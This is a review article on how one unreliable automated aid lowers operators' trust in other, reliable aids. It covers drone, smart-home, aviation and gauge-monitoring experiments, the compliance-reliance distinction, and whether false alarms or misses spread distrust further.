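# System-Wide Trust: How One Faulty Automated Aid Affects Trust in the Others

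## Trust in one aid, trust in several, and how the spread of distrust is measured

When people supervise several automated aids at once and one makes errors, they often trust the others less too, even those that work correctly. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this pattern system-wide trust and contrast it with component-specific trust, in which only the faulty aid loses trust. The difference matters wherever one person watches many machines, as in control rooms, cockpits and drone operations.

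Suppose an operator watches four search drones. Each drone flies over its own sector, analyses its own camera feed, and either sends the message "target present" or stays silent. Three of the drones are nearly always right. The fourth, in the northern sector, keeps reporting vehicles that turn out to be rocks and shadows, and the operator soon learns to check its video before acting on its messages. Then one of the three reliable drones reports a vehicle. If the operator acts on that message as readily as before, the distrust is still limited to the northern drone, but if the operator now checks the reliable drone's video too, the distrust has spread, and the operator loses time on a check that the drone's record doesn't justify.

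### Aids, errors and trust

Each drone is an automated aid, a machine that gives the operator a diagnosis or recommendation to accept or reject. An aid's reliability is the share of its judgements that are correct. It can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it reports something that is not there, and a miss, when it fails to report something that is.

A reliability figure counts these errors together, so it can hide a difference between how accurate an aid is when it reports something and when it doesn't. Suppose the northern drone surveys 100 places, 20 of which hold a vehicle, and reports vehicles at all 20 and at 30 empty places. With 30 errors in 100 judgements, its reliability is 70%. But only 20 of its 50 reports are correct, while it is right about all 50 places where it reports nothing.

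An operator therefore has reason to treat the drone's reports and its silences differently. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the aid signals, from reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. According to Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance should depend on the chance that a signal is correct, which false alarms lower, and reliance on the chance that a silence is correct, which misses lower. For the northern drone these chances are 40% and 100%, so a sensible operator would verify its reports and relax while it is quiet. Some papers use "reliance" more loosely, for the share of trials on which the operator's decision matches the aid's, which is more clearly called the agreement rate.

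Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that most later work on the subject cites, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. In a sequence they borrow from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand and the effort of switching an aid on can all make an operator's use of an aid differ from their trust in it. The drone operator may trust a drone completely but still check its video because the shift is slow, and may accept a report from a drone that deserves no trust when six messages are waiting.

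Calibration is the match between trust and an aid's actual reliability. Trust that exceeds reliability is overtrust, which leads people to misuse automation. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of reliability leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates good automation from bad. Someone who gives a 60% reliable aid and a 95% reliable aid nearly the same trust rating has poor resolution, whatever the average of the two ratings.

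### Two hypotheses, and two meanings of "system-wide"

Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of each part of a system rather than those of the entire system. Keller and Rice (2009), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, turned this difference of degree into two rival hypotheses and gave them the names now in use.

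The component-specific hypothesis is that trust in each aid depends only on that aid's own performance. Lee and Moray had already found something close to this in the early 1990s, among people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The system-wide hypothesis is that trust in each aid depends on how the whole set performs.

The second hypothesis, system-wide trust, has a strong form and a weaker, partial form, which the literature seldom separates. In the strong form, the operator has one trust value for the fleet and applies it to every drone. In the partial form, the operator knows which drone is bad and trusts it least, but trusts the good drones somewhat less than their performance warrants. This loss is called pull-down. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, first describe the strong form, in which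 an operator disregards the individual aid's reliability and judges it by the system as a whole. They then restate the idea, after the phrase "in other words", as one unreliable aid lowering trust in the others, which is a much weaker claim. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, explicitly count any contamination between components, however small, as system-wide trust.

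The label then covers very different operators. One who held the strong form would check the northern drone no more often than the others, and so would act on many of its false reports. One with partial pull-down would catch those false reports but waste some effort checking the good drones. A finding of "system-wide trust" does not by itself show which kind of operator was at the console, and a designer would want to help the two in different ways.

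### Mixed sets against uniform sets

To find out whether distrust has spread, an experimenter has to know how much people trust a good aid when the aids around it are equally reliable. The cleanest way is to compare two sets of aids. In the mixed set, the aids differ in reliability, with, for example, three drones at 90% and one at 70%. In the uniform set, all four drones are at 90%. The experimenter compares trust in a 90% drone from the mixed set with trust in a 90% drone from the uniform set. Because the two drones have the same record and differ only in the drones around them, lower trust in the mixed set is evidence that distrust has spread, an effect called pull-down.

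The last condition in the design is a set of four 70% drones. If people trust a 70% drone more when it is grouped with good drones than when it is grouped with other 70% drones, the good drones have caused a pull-up. Ross's (2008) doctoral dissertation, *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, used this kind of contrast to examine teammates of mixed or same abilities.

Measuring whether distrust spreads requires comparing the good drones' ratings in the mixed set with their ratings in the uniform set, where every drone is reliable. Suppose that in the mixed set people rate the faulty drone at 55 out of 100 and the good drones at 75. The 20-point gap rules out the strong form of system-wide trust, in which all four ratings would be equal. It doesn't show that trust is entirely component-specific, because the faulty drone may still have lowered the good drones' ratings.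 People might have rated them at 80 in the uniform set.

Another shortcut is to compare the same people before and after an aid starts to fail. Lopez and colleagues did this with 82 students who set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through voice assistants. All four lighting systems worked perfectly for 12 trials, then the living-room system was only 60% reliable for the next 48. Among students who had a single assistant for the whole house, average trust in the three rooms that still worked perfectly rose from about 46 to about 65 on a 100-point scale. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of system-wide trust, because only the living room's reliability had changed. They concede that the students may still have been learning that the other rooms were reliable, and 12 trials is not many. But students who had four assistants, one per room, did as many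 trials and showed no such rise, so practice alone cannot explain it. The study had no group with four perfect rooms throughout, which would have shown how much practice contributed.

Rice and colleagues avoided that problem with a separate control group. Some of their online respondents imagined a trip on which one device failed, and others imagined the same trip without the failure. The researchers measured lost trust against the no-failure group's average.

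Even with the full mixed-versus-uniform design, the effects of workload can be mistaken for distrust. A mixed set produces more errors than a uniform set of good aids, so the operator is busier. If the operator then accepts or rejects the good drones' reports differently, part of the change may come from workload rather than distrust. Collecting trust ratings as well as behaviour helps to separate the two, but only partly.

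### A simple weighting

A small formula keeps the hypotheses apart. It is a device for exposition, not a model from the experimental literature:

trust in aid *i* = (1 − *w*) × (trust that aid *i*'s own record would earn) + *w* × (average of that quantity over the whole set)

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. At *w* = 0 the average has no effect and trust is component-specific. At *w* = 1 trust depends only on the average, so every aid receives the same trust, which is the strong system-wide form. Values in between give partial pull-down.

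In an invented example, each of the three good drones has a trust rating of 80 based on its own record, and the northern drone has 40. These ratings need not equal the drones' reliability in per cent. The average over the four drones is (80 + 80 + 80 + 40) / 4 = 70. With *w* = 0.5, trust in a good drone is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75, and trust in the northern drone is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55.

| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
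|---|---|---|---|
| Good drone in the mixed set | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| Northern drone in the mixed set | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Good drone in a uniform set of good drones | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Faulty drone in a uniform set of faulty drones | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In a uniform set, the average equals the trust each drone would get on its own, so *w* makes no difference and the set can serve as a baseline. The pull-down on a good drone in the middle column is 80 − 75 = 5 points, and the pull-up on the northern drone is 55 − 40 = 15 points.

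With one faulty aid in a set of *n*, the pull-down equals *w* times the difference in earned trust, divided by *n*. In this case, that is 0.5 × 40 / 4 = 5 points. With the same *w*, it would be 10 points for one good and one bad drone, and 2.5 points for eight drones with one bad. So if people average in this way, pull-down should shrink as the number of good aids grows, without any change in how people think. Small effects are also hard to detect. In the smart-home study, students' ratings of the three good rooms had standard deviations between 34 and 41 points. With that much scatter, detecting a 5-point pull-down between two separate groups would take several hundred people in each, so a study with 40 per group could find no significant pull-down even if *w* is above zero.

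The formula can also fail. It implies that the good drones together lose as many points as the bad one gains (three drones lose 5 each, and the northern drone gains 15). If a failure lowers people's trust in automation generally, every drone would lose trust and nothing would balance the loss. People may also give a failing aid more than its equal share in the average. And if the living room's failure caused some smart-home students to trust the good rooms more, the formula would need a negative weight for those students. The bad room would have made the others look better by contrast instead of lowering trust in them.

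### Ratings, agreement, response time and checking

The most common measure of trust is a rating. Lopez and colleagues had each student rate their trust in the automation separately for every room. Separate ratings are essential because a questionnaire about "the system" as a whole yields only one number, from which researchers cannot tell whether distrust spread from one part to another.

The timing of the rating also matters. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people do a picture-recognition task with a single aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and took a trust rating after each of 40 trials instead of one at the end. Failures changed the ratings more than successes did, and a failure lowered trust more when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right. A rating taken right after a run of failures will therefore differ from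 one taken twenty good trials later, and two studies of the same four aids could disagree about pull-down simply because they collected ratings at different times.

Agreement rate records what people do, but people also agree with an aid for reasons unrelated to trust. Suppose an operator ignores the aid and is right on 80% of trials. If there are two possible answers and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's, the operator will match a 90% reliable aid on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of trials, and a 70% reliable aid on 62%. Trust plays no part in this 12-point difference, though it looks like well-placed distrust of the worse aid. Comparing two equally reliable aids, one in a mixed set and one in a uniform set, removes this artefact.

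Wiczorek and colleagues handled the same problem with an unaided baseline. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In some blocks they had no help, and in others a red or green cue came before each picture. The researchers used the students' hits and false alarms to compute a threshold, the amount of evidence a student needed before declaring a target. Compliance was the unaided threshold minus the threshold after a red cue. Reliance was the threshold after a green cue minus the unaided threshold. A score of zero means that the cue did not change the threshold.

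The baseline also showed that the students gave the better cues too little weight, which hurt their performance. Following those cues every time would have given them a sensitivity score of 3.03 (higher means better at telling targets from non-targets), but using both the cues and their own eyes, they scored 2.05 in one block and 2.39 in another.

Response time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. An operator who studies the video before accepting a drone's report answers more slowly than one who accepts it at once, but fatigue or other messages can also slow the answer. Where the set-up allows it, a better measure is how often the operator opens each drone's video feed. Checking takes time and effort, so an operator who trusts a drone has a reason to stop checking it. With several drones, however, time spent checking the faulty one is not available for checking the others, so fewer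 checks on a good drone can reflect either trust or a lack of time.

Counts of checks have also been used to study trust between AI models. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) treats trust within a team of models as a drop in costly verification, relative to the same model without memory. After a single failure, some models rechecked mainly the teammate that had failed, while others grew more cautious toward the whole team. These two patterns closely resemble the two hypotheses, but they are not evidence about human operators.

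Different measures taken from the same people do not always agree. In the smart-home study, the number of voices changed how students rated the rooms but had no detectable effect on how often they used the automation in each room. Rice and colleagues, who collected only survey answers, warn that what people say may differ from what they do.

### Rated trust and actual use among 17 Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied that gap in 17 Army-rated aviators, 16 of them men, who had about 2,190 flight hours on average. Their report is *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory technical report 2026-01).

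Each aviator flew four simulated trials of about five minutes. In each trial they monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target with a joystick and managed resources, all at the same time. Automation was available for all four jobs. The aviators could switch it on themselves, which Ranes and colleagues call "delegation", or accept an on-screen prompt that appeared when their performance dipped, which they call "compliance". They use "reliance" for the share of time that the automation was on. Meyer defines "compliance" and "reliance" differently. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, in random order.

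Before the trials, the researchers used a six-item questionnaire to measure each aviator's general propensity to trust technology. After each trial, the aviators completed a 12-item checklist on their trust in the automation they had just used. Aviators who were more inclined to trust technology in general also gave higher ratings after the trials (p = .047). Neither rating significantly predicted delegation, acceptance of prompts or time with the automation on (p ≥ .386 in all tests).

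The type of task and the workload predicted use far better. Over the 68 trials, aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They accepted prompts more often when they rated their workload higher. An extra 10% of time with the automation on was associated with about one more point of task score, but with no detectable difference in how hard the work felt. The aviators switched the automation on at similar rates whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough for a busy pilot.

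Another possible explanation is that the aviators did not notice the differences in reliability. The simulation approximated each reliability level by adjusting how fast the automation responded and how tightly it held its targets, and each aviator had four jobs to do in five minutes.

The sample is also very small for a null result. With one questionnaire score per person, a correlation among 17 people has to exceed about 0.48 to reach the usual significance threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Ranes and colleagues list the sample size as a limitation, along with the narrow range of reliability and a simulation simpler than real flight. The study is a good reason not to treat a trust rating as a stand-in for behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that trust and behaviour are unrelated. Lee and See's account predicts a loose connection anyway,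 because workload and effort affect whether people act on their trust.

Because of its design, the study does not show whether distrust spreads from one aid to another. Reliability changed between trials but was the same for all four automations within a trial, so the aviators never worked with aids of differing reliability at the same time. They also completed only one checklist per trial, covering all the automation, so an aviator who deeply distrusted only the tracking automation could have returned the same score as one who distrusted all four a little.

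## Gauge-monitoring experiments with two to four aids

In the conference paper *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) gave 36 participants two gauges to monitor, each with its own aid, and the aids differed in reliability. While monitoring the gauges, participants also used a control to follow a moving target, a pursuit tracking task that stood in for flying an uncrewed aircraft.

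*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, the journal article that named the two hypotheses, is officially dated December 2009, but later papers usually cite it as 2010. Rice and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants checked two gauges for system errors while flying a simulated uncrewed aircraft, with aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable depending on the condition. Participants were free to follow or ignore an aid's diagnosis. The faulty aids evidently gave false alarms, since Rice and colleagues list a switch from false alarms to misses among the changes in the follow-up.

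Keller and Rice's conclusion matches the strong form of system-wide trust, in which people combine their experience of both gauges' aids into one perceived reliability for the whole system instead of evaluating each aid independently.

### The comparison behind "one overall value"

Testing whether people hold a single value for both aids requires comparing the two aids within a mixed pair, rather than comparing the mixed pair with a uniform pair, as is usual. If people do hold a single value, they should follow a perfect aid and a 75% reliable aid equally readily. If they also weight the two records equally, that value is (100 + 75) / 2 = 87.5%, so they should behave much like people who have two 85% reliable aids.

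Small studies often miss real differences, so they can wrongly suggest that people treat two aids alike. If all 36 people provide scores for both aids, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation of the difference scores. If Keller and Rice put 12 participants in each of three conditions, the difference within one condition would have to be nearly twice that size. In either case, a moderate tendency to favour the better aid could go unnoticed. Evidence of pull-down doesn't have this weakness, because it consists of a difference that researchers found.

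The two-gauge design also allowed other explanations. Rice and colleagues point out that with two gauges, the unreliable aid was half of the system. Someone who sees half of the automation fail may reasonably distrust all of it, but might not if the faulty aid were one of many.

The tracking task is another possible explanation. To judge each aid on its own record, participants have to notice which aid was wrong and recall this when that aid next gives a diagnosis. People who are busy following a target may remember only that the aids are sometimes wrong.

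Participants may also not have known the reliabilities. If an 85% aid and a 75% aid each make 20 judgements, with errors falling at random, there is a 27% chance that the better aid makes at least as many errors as the worse one. A participant who learns from experience could therefore easily fail to tell them apart, or rank them the wrong way round. Ignorance is a much less convincing explanation when one aid is perfect. A 75% aid has only about a 6% chance of making ten judgements without an error, and a participant who notices its first error knows it is the worse aid.

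### Four gauges, no tracking, and misses

*Using system-wide trust theory to make predictions about dependence* (Rice and Geels, 2010) addressed all of these explanations in one follow-up. The experiment used four gauges, with three perfect aids for every imperfect one, and dropped the tracking task so that participants only had to monitor. The faulty aid made misses instead of false alarms, and Rice and Geels varied how much information and feedback participants received. The system-wide pattern appeared in almost all versions of the experiment.

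The faulty aid was now one of four, so the pattern doesn't require half of the aids to be faulty. It also doesn't require a demanding second task, although the evidence for this is a little weaker. Rice and Geels's participants no longer had to track a target, but they had to keep four records in mind instead of two. The extra memory load could still have led them to treat the aids as a group. A single-task experiment with two gauges would have separated the two kinds of load.

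The effect survived, so none of the old features can be essential to it. But because so many features changed at once, the two experiments can't show how much each one contributed, or whether the effect was larger or smaller with four gauges than with two.

The switch to misses also meant that distrust would show in reliance, in Meyer's sense, instead of compliance. In Keller and Rice's experiment, a participant whose distrust spread to the perfect aid would hesitate when that aid reported a failure. In Rice and Geels's experiment, such a participant would keep watching the gauge even when its perfect aid was correctly silent, which takes attention all the time, not just when an alarm goes off.

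Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A participant who checks the gauge after a false alarm can see that nothing is wrong, but one who relaxes while the aid is silent may never find out that it missed a failure. Feedback matters more with miss-prone aids because without it the faulty aid may seem as reliable as the other three. An experiment with eight gauges later compared the two kinds of error directly.

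### What information and feedback changed

In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used a four-gauge task, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. They were concerned that two aids might be too few to generalise from. Overall performance improved when participants received information and feedback about the aids, but their agreement rates still followed a strategy that Geels and colleagues call "largely" system-wide.

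It may seem odd that people made better decisions without learning to treat the aids differently. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Imagine a set of three perfect aids and one 70% aid, with two possible answers for each judgement, "failure" and "no failure". The average reliability is 92.5%. A participant who agrees with every aid 80% of the time, whether or not the aid is right, will be correct on

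0.80 × 0.925 + 0.20 × 0.075 = 75.5% of judgements.

If feedback convinces this participant that the aids are mostly good, and agreement with all of them rises to 95%, the score rises by nearly 13 points to about 88%. The participant still does not distinguish the faulty aid from the others.

Now suppose another participant does tell the aids apart, always accepting the three perfect aids' diagnoses and reading the fourth gauge without help, with 85% accuracy. This participant is correct on 96.25% of judgements, compared with 92.5% for someone who agrees with all four aids every time. In this example, telling the aids apart improves accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while trusting the whole set more improves it by about 13. Overall performance is therefore a poor guide to whether people have learned to tell the aids apart, and participants who treat them alike lose little accuracy.

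Feedback could also have improved performance by teaching people what a failing gauge looks like. They would then do better with every aid, including the faulty one, without changing their opinion of any aid.

The result weakens the explanation that people treat the aids alike because they don't know the reliabilities, since participants who received information about the aids still showed much of the pattern. But people who are told an aid's reliability may not use that knowledge while watching four similar gauges. They may forget which gauge has the bad aid, or remember it and not find it worth acting on because doing so would add little to their score. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by asking participants, at the end, to estimate each aid's reliability. Accurate estimates with equal agreement rates would mean that people knew the difference and chose to treat the aids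 alike. Equal estimates would mean that they had formed one value for all the aids.

A fair test would also have to let participants benefit from distinguishing the faulty aid from the others, because a finding that information had no effect is most informative when using that information would have helped. In the example above, a participant whose unaided accuracy was 70% would gain nothing by ignoring the faulty aid. The benefit grows as people get better at reading the gauges themselves, or as errors on the faulty gauge have worse consequences.

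### One value for all aids, or a partial pull-down

Researchers have described the same group of findings differently. Keller and Rice write in their conference paper that people derive one overall value. Geels and colleagues describe that result more cautiously, as a tendency to treat the two aids as one unit, and call their own result largely system-wide. Looking back in 2016, Rice and colleagues write that operators who find one aid unreliable treat all the others as unreliable too.

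If one bad aid makes people treat every aid as bad, as in that last description, they are judging the set by its worst member rather than its average. Both rules lead people to treat all the aids alike, so the comparison inside the pair cannot distinguish them, but they have very different consequences. The table gives the reliability that people would attribute to each aid under four rules, for an invented pair and an invented set of four, each with one 70% aid and the rest perfect. The partial rule goes halfway from an aid's own record to the average, a weight of 0.5 in the earlier formula.

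| Rule people might follow | Pair: perfect aid | Pair: 70% aid | Set of four: perfect aids | Set of four: 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each aid's own record | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Halfway to the average | 92.5% | 77.5% | 96.25% | 81.25% |
| Average of all aids | 85% | 85% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Worst aid in the set | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Under the averaging rule in a set of four, people underrate each perfect aid by 7.5 points and overrate the faulty one by 22.5. Overrating the faulty aid is the more serious of these mistakes. It is dangerous when that aid is prone to misses, because the operator relaxes while it is silent and a failure goes unnoticed. Under the worst-aid rule, people rate the faulty aid correctly and underrate each perfect aid by 30 points, so they waste effort on checks but do not trust the faulty aid too much.

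Two kinds of experiment could tell these rules apart. The first would include a set made up entirely of 70% aids. People who average should follow a 70% aid more readily when its companions are perfect than when they are equally bad, while people who judge by the worst aid should follow it equally in both sets. The second would add good aids and change nothing else. When the set grows from two aids to four, the pull-down should halve if people average and stay the same if they judge by the worst aid. Comparing Keller and Rice's two gauges with Rice and Geels's four doesn't provide this test, because the task and the type of error also changed.

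Agreement rates make the question harder still, because people agree more often with the better aid even when they don't trust it more. A participant who accepts any aid's diagnosis on 80% of judgements, and otherwise reads the gauge with 90% accuracy, agrees with a perfect aid 98% of the time and with a 70% aid about 93% of the time. So a "largely" system-wide pattern with a small gap in agreement between good and bad aids could come from a single trust value, and the gap alone doesn't refute Keller and Rice.

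Agreement is easier to interpret for a perfect aid, because every disagreement with it is a mistake by the operator. If agreement falls when the aid's companion is faulty, the operator has rejected correct advice. Even then, some of the drop could come from the extra work that a faulty companion causes, which makes Rice and Geels's removal of the tracking task valuable.

The three experiments make a good case that an unreliable aid affects how people use a perfect one beside it, even when most of the aids are reliable and people have information about them. The case that people hold one trust value for all aids is weaker. It requires showing that people treat good and bad aids equally, which is hard to do with a small sample, and the researchers' wording in the later experiments allows for exceptions. The results are at least as consistent with a faulty aid partly lowering trust in the others,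 by enough to matter. In 2022, Lopez and colleagues still called it an "unresolved question" whether people distinguish between subsystems or treat them as a single system.

### A small base of participants and researchers

Rice and colleagues acknowledge that Keller and Rice's sample was small and came from a single university, which limits how far the result generalises. Stephen Rice was an author of all three studies. A shared task and way of scoring agreement can carry the same flaw from one experiment to the next, though his authorship is no reason to doubt the studies. The two four-gauge studies are so similar in design, including the information and feedback, that it would be generous to count them as two independent confirmations.

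All three also used gauges. Rice and Geels wanted to know whether the system-wide strategy was pervasive across domains, but adding gauges and removing the tracking task only tests it across versions of one monitoring task. The aids in these experiments did the same job on similar instruments, and people may be more inclined to judge such aids as a group than, say, an autopilot and a fuel warning light.

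Laboratory participants also use their aids only briefly, while a control-room operator may work with the same ones for years. Twenty faultless judgements don't prove that an aid is perfect, since one that errs on average once in seven judgements would still produce such a run about 5% of the time. When an aid's record is this short, people have some reason to consider how the other aids perform, but this reason fades as the record grows. An experiment lasting weeks could therefore find much less pull-down than one lasting an hour, without contradicting it.

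Experience with the equipment may also matter. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones around it. The pilots had different training from Keller and Rice's participants and also supervised a different kind of aid, so their result can't be attributed to expertise alone.

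## False alarms and misses: which errors spread distrust further

The faulty aid gave false alarms in Keller and Rice's experiment and missed events in Rice and Geels's. But the experiments differed in too many other ways to show which kind of error does more harm to trust in the other aids. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance offers a testable prediction.

### What the compliance-reliance model predicts for a perfect neighbour

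On Meyer's model, false alarms should weaken only the operator's response to signals, and misses only the operator's confidence in silence.

Suppose a 70% reliable aid makes 100 judgements, 50 of them during a real failure. If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid signals 80 times and is right 50 times (62.5%), while its 20 silences are all correct. If all 30 are misses, its 20 signals are all correct, while 50 of its 80 silences (62.5%) are correct.

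If the operator also uses seven perfect aids, whose signals and silences are always correct, the model alone gives the operator no reason to doubt any of them, and trust should be component-specific. Distrust can spread only if the operator fails to keep the aids' records apart. The table shows what an operator would conclude by pooling all eight records but still separating signals from silences.

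| The faulty aid's 30 errors | Correct signals: faulty aid | Correct signals: all eight pooled | Correct silences: faulty aid | Correct silences: all eight pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 62.5% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Misses | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 93% |

This operator would hesitate slightly over a perfect aid's signals if a neighbouring aid gave false alarms, and would watch the perfect aid's gauge more closely if the neighbouring aid missed failures. Each type of error would change only one of these behaviours, and both types would spread distrust equally far.

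The equality depends on failures being common. Suppose only 10 judgements in 100 involve a real failure, and the faulty aid makes five errors. If they are false alarms, the eight aids give 85 signals, of which 80 (94%) are right. If they are misses, the aids are silent 725 times, of which 720 (more than 99%) are right. The false alarms therefore give the operator much more reason to doubt signals than the misses give to doubt silences. Where failures are rare, as they are in most control rooms, false alarms should spread distrust further than misses, even if people react to both errors in the same way.

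### Eight gauges and one faulty aid

Two 2013 publications describe a test with eight gauges: the journal article *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, and the conference paper *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, by Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice. Participants watched the gauges for system failures, and each gauge had its own aid. The first aid was 70% reliable and produced either false alarms or misses, while the other seven never made an error. According to Rice and colleagues, the journal article also had a condition in which the first aid was perfect, which provides the uniform set needed to measure pull-down.

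Both kinds of error lowered dependence on the seven perfect aids. False alarms lowered it more, in compliance and in reliance.

The result for compliance is roughly what a pooling operator would produce, but the result for reliance is not. One aid's false alarms are not evidence of whether another aid's silence is correct, yet they made participants doubt the perfect aids' silence more than misses did. On Meyer's model, misses should have had the larger effect on reliance.

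Distrust spread in the experiment even though only one of the eight aids was faulty. The average reliability of the set was 96.25%, so an operator who judged every aid by that average would underrate each perfect aid by less than 4 percentage points. The participants may have weighted the faulty aid more heavily than the others, as people would if they judged a set partly by its worst member.

The two publications share two authors and nearly the same design, and may report overlapping data, so they amount to a single finding without a replication. Rice and colleagues note that the journal article used a larger sample than the earlier gauge studies, which allows a more accurate estimate of the effect's size. Still, the evidence that false alarms spread distrust further than misses comes from one research group and one kind of task.

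### False alarms also change how people treat silence

Earlier work with one aid makes the result for reliance less odd. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while they monitored a gauge. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. Students had to work out its value and decide whether it had left a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

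Eight students had no aid and eight had a perfect one. The other two groups of eight had aids that were right on 60% of 80 trials. One group's aid made 32 false alarms, and the other's made 32 misses. Half of the trials contained a real failure. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect, and later excluded one student from the miss group for unusually poor tracking.

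Misses did not affect compliance, as Meyer's model predicts. When the miss-prone aid signaled a real failure, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds.

But false alarms also affected reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students tracked the ball in the opening seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert, when a student whose aid never misses a failure can ignore the gauge. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, even on trials when nothing failed and the aid stayed silent. Their average tracking error was also higher than the miss group's (243 against 182), but with groups this small the difference was not significant.

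Eye movements fit this result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked as they flew a simulated drone with an imperfect system monitor. According to Dixon and colleagues' summary, frequent false alarms drew attention to the raw gauge readings and away from the other tasks, which should happen only with misses under Meyer's model.

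However, the effect on reliance looks different in agreement rates than in tracking. When the aid was correctly silent, students in the false-alarm group agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for students with the perfect aid and 82% for the miss group. The false alarms took students' attention but hardly changed their final answers. The 92% is a rough figure because the false-alarm-prone aid was silent on only eight trials per student.

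The poor tracking has another possible explanation. The false-alarm-prone aid signalled on 72 of 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one. A student who expects an alert nine times out of ten has good reason to look at the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues consider this but point out that looking early should have made these students respond faster, and they were slower. That doesn't rule it out, since someone can look early and still double-check. The frequent alerts may also have been disruptive in themselves.

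If false alarms do weaken reliance on the aid that gives them, the prediction for neighbouring aids changes. An operator who pools the aids' records should then doubt both the signals and the silences of a perfect aid whose neighbour gives false alarms, but only the silences of one whose neighbour misses failures. This would explain why the effect of false alarms spread to reliance with eight gauges. It wouldn't explain why false alarms affected reliance more than misses did, because in Dixon and colleagues' experiment the miss group agreed with its aid's correct silences less than the false-alarm group did.

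Dixon and colleagues offer an explanation that could also apply here. False alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that operators may conclude that the automation is error-prone in general, without distinguishing between types of error. An operator who thinks "this equipment makes mistakes" has no particular reason to limit the thought to signals, or to one gauge. On this account, false alarms spread distrust further because they are more likely to produce a general judgement, while a miss leaves the operator with a narrower worry about whether the aid's silence can be trusted. The researchers caution that their results aren't enough to reject the idea that a single process governs both responses.

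### Noticing an error, and paying for it

Misses may cause less distrust than false alarms because they are harder to notice. Suppose one aid makes 30 false alarms in 100 judgements and another makes 30 misses, and the operator notices every false alarm but only half of the misses. The first aid will seem 70% reliable and the second 85%. If distrust grows in proportion to the errors noticed, the second aid will cause half as much distrust, so less could spread to the other aids. People watching eight gauges may overlook an even larger share of the misses.

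False alarms also make the operator leave other work, check the gauge and return. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, reports an experiment with 60 students in which this interruption was very small. Students earned three points a second for keeping the mouse on a moving box. A tone sounded when a hidden window might contain a full cart, worth another 100 points. The researchers compared four versions of the aid that were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones but differed in how readily they sounded the tone, with false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%.

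The students responded to about 97% of the tones whichever version they had, with no detectable difference in speed. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any real penalty for checking, and the scoring supports their explanation. If looking at the cart takes two seconds, a student gives up six points for a chance at 100, so looking is worthwhile whenever the tone is right more than about 6% of the time. The students could therefore tolerate false alarms. Their indifference to misses is harder to interpret because they were not told when the aid missed something and may not have noticed.

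The spread of distrust from false alarms should therefore depend on how much each check disrupts the operator's other work. An operator with nothing else to do may keep responding to every aid, while one who has to interrupt a demanding task may start to ignore the reliable aids as well. The gauge experiments did not vary this disruption while holding everything else constant.

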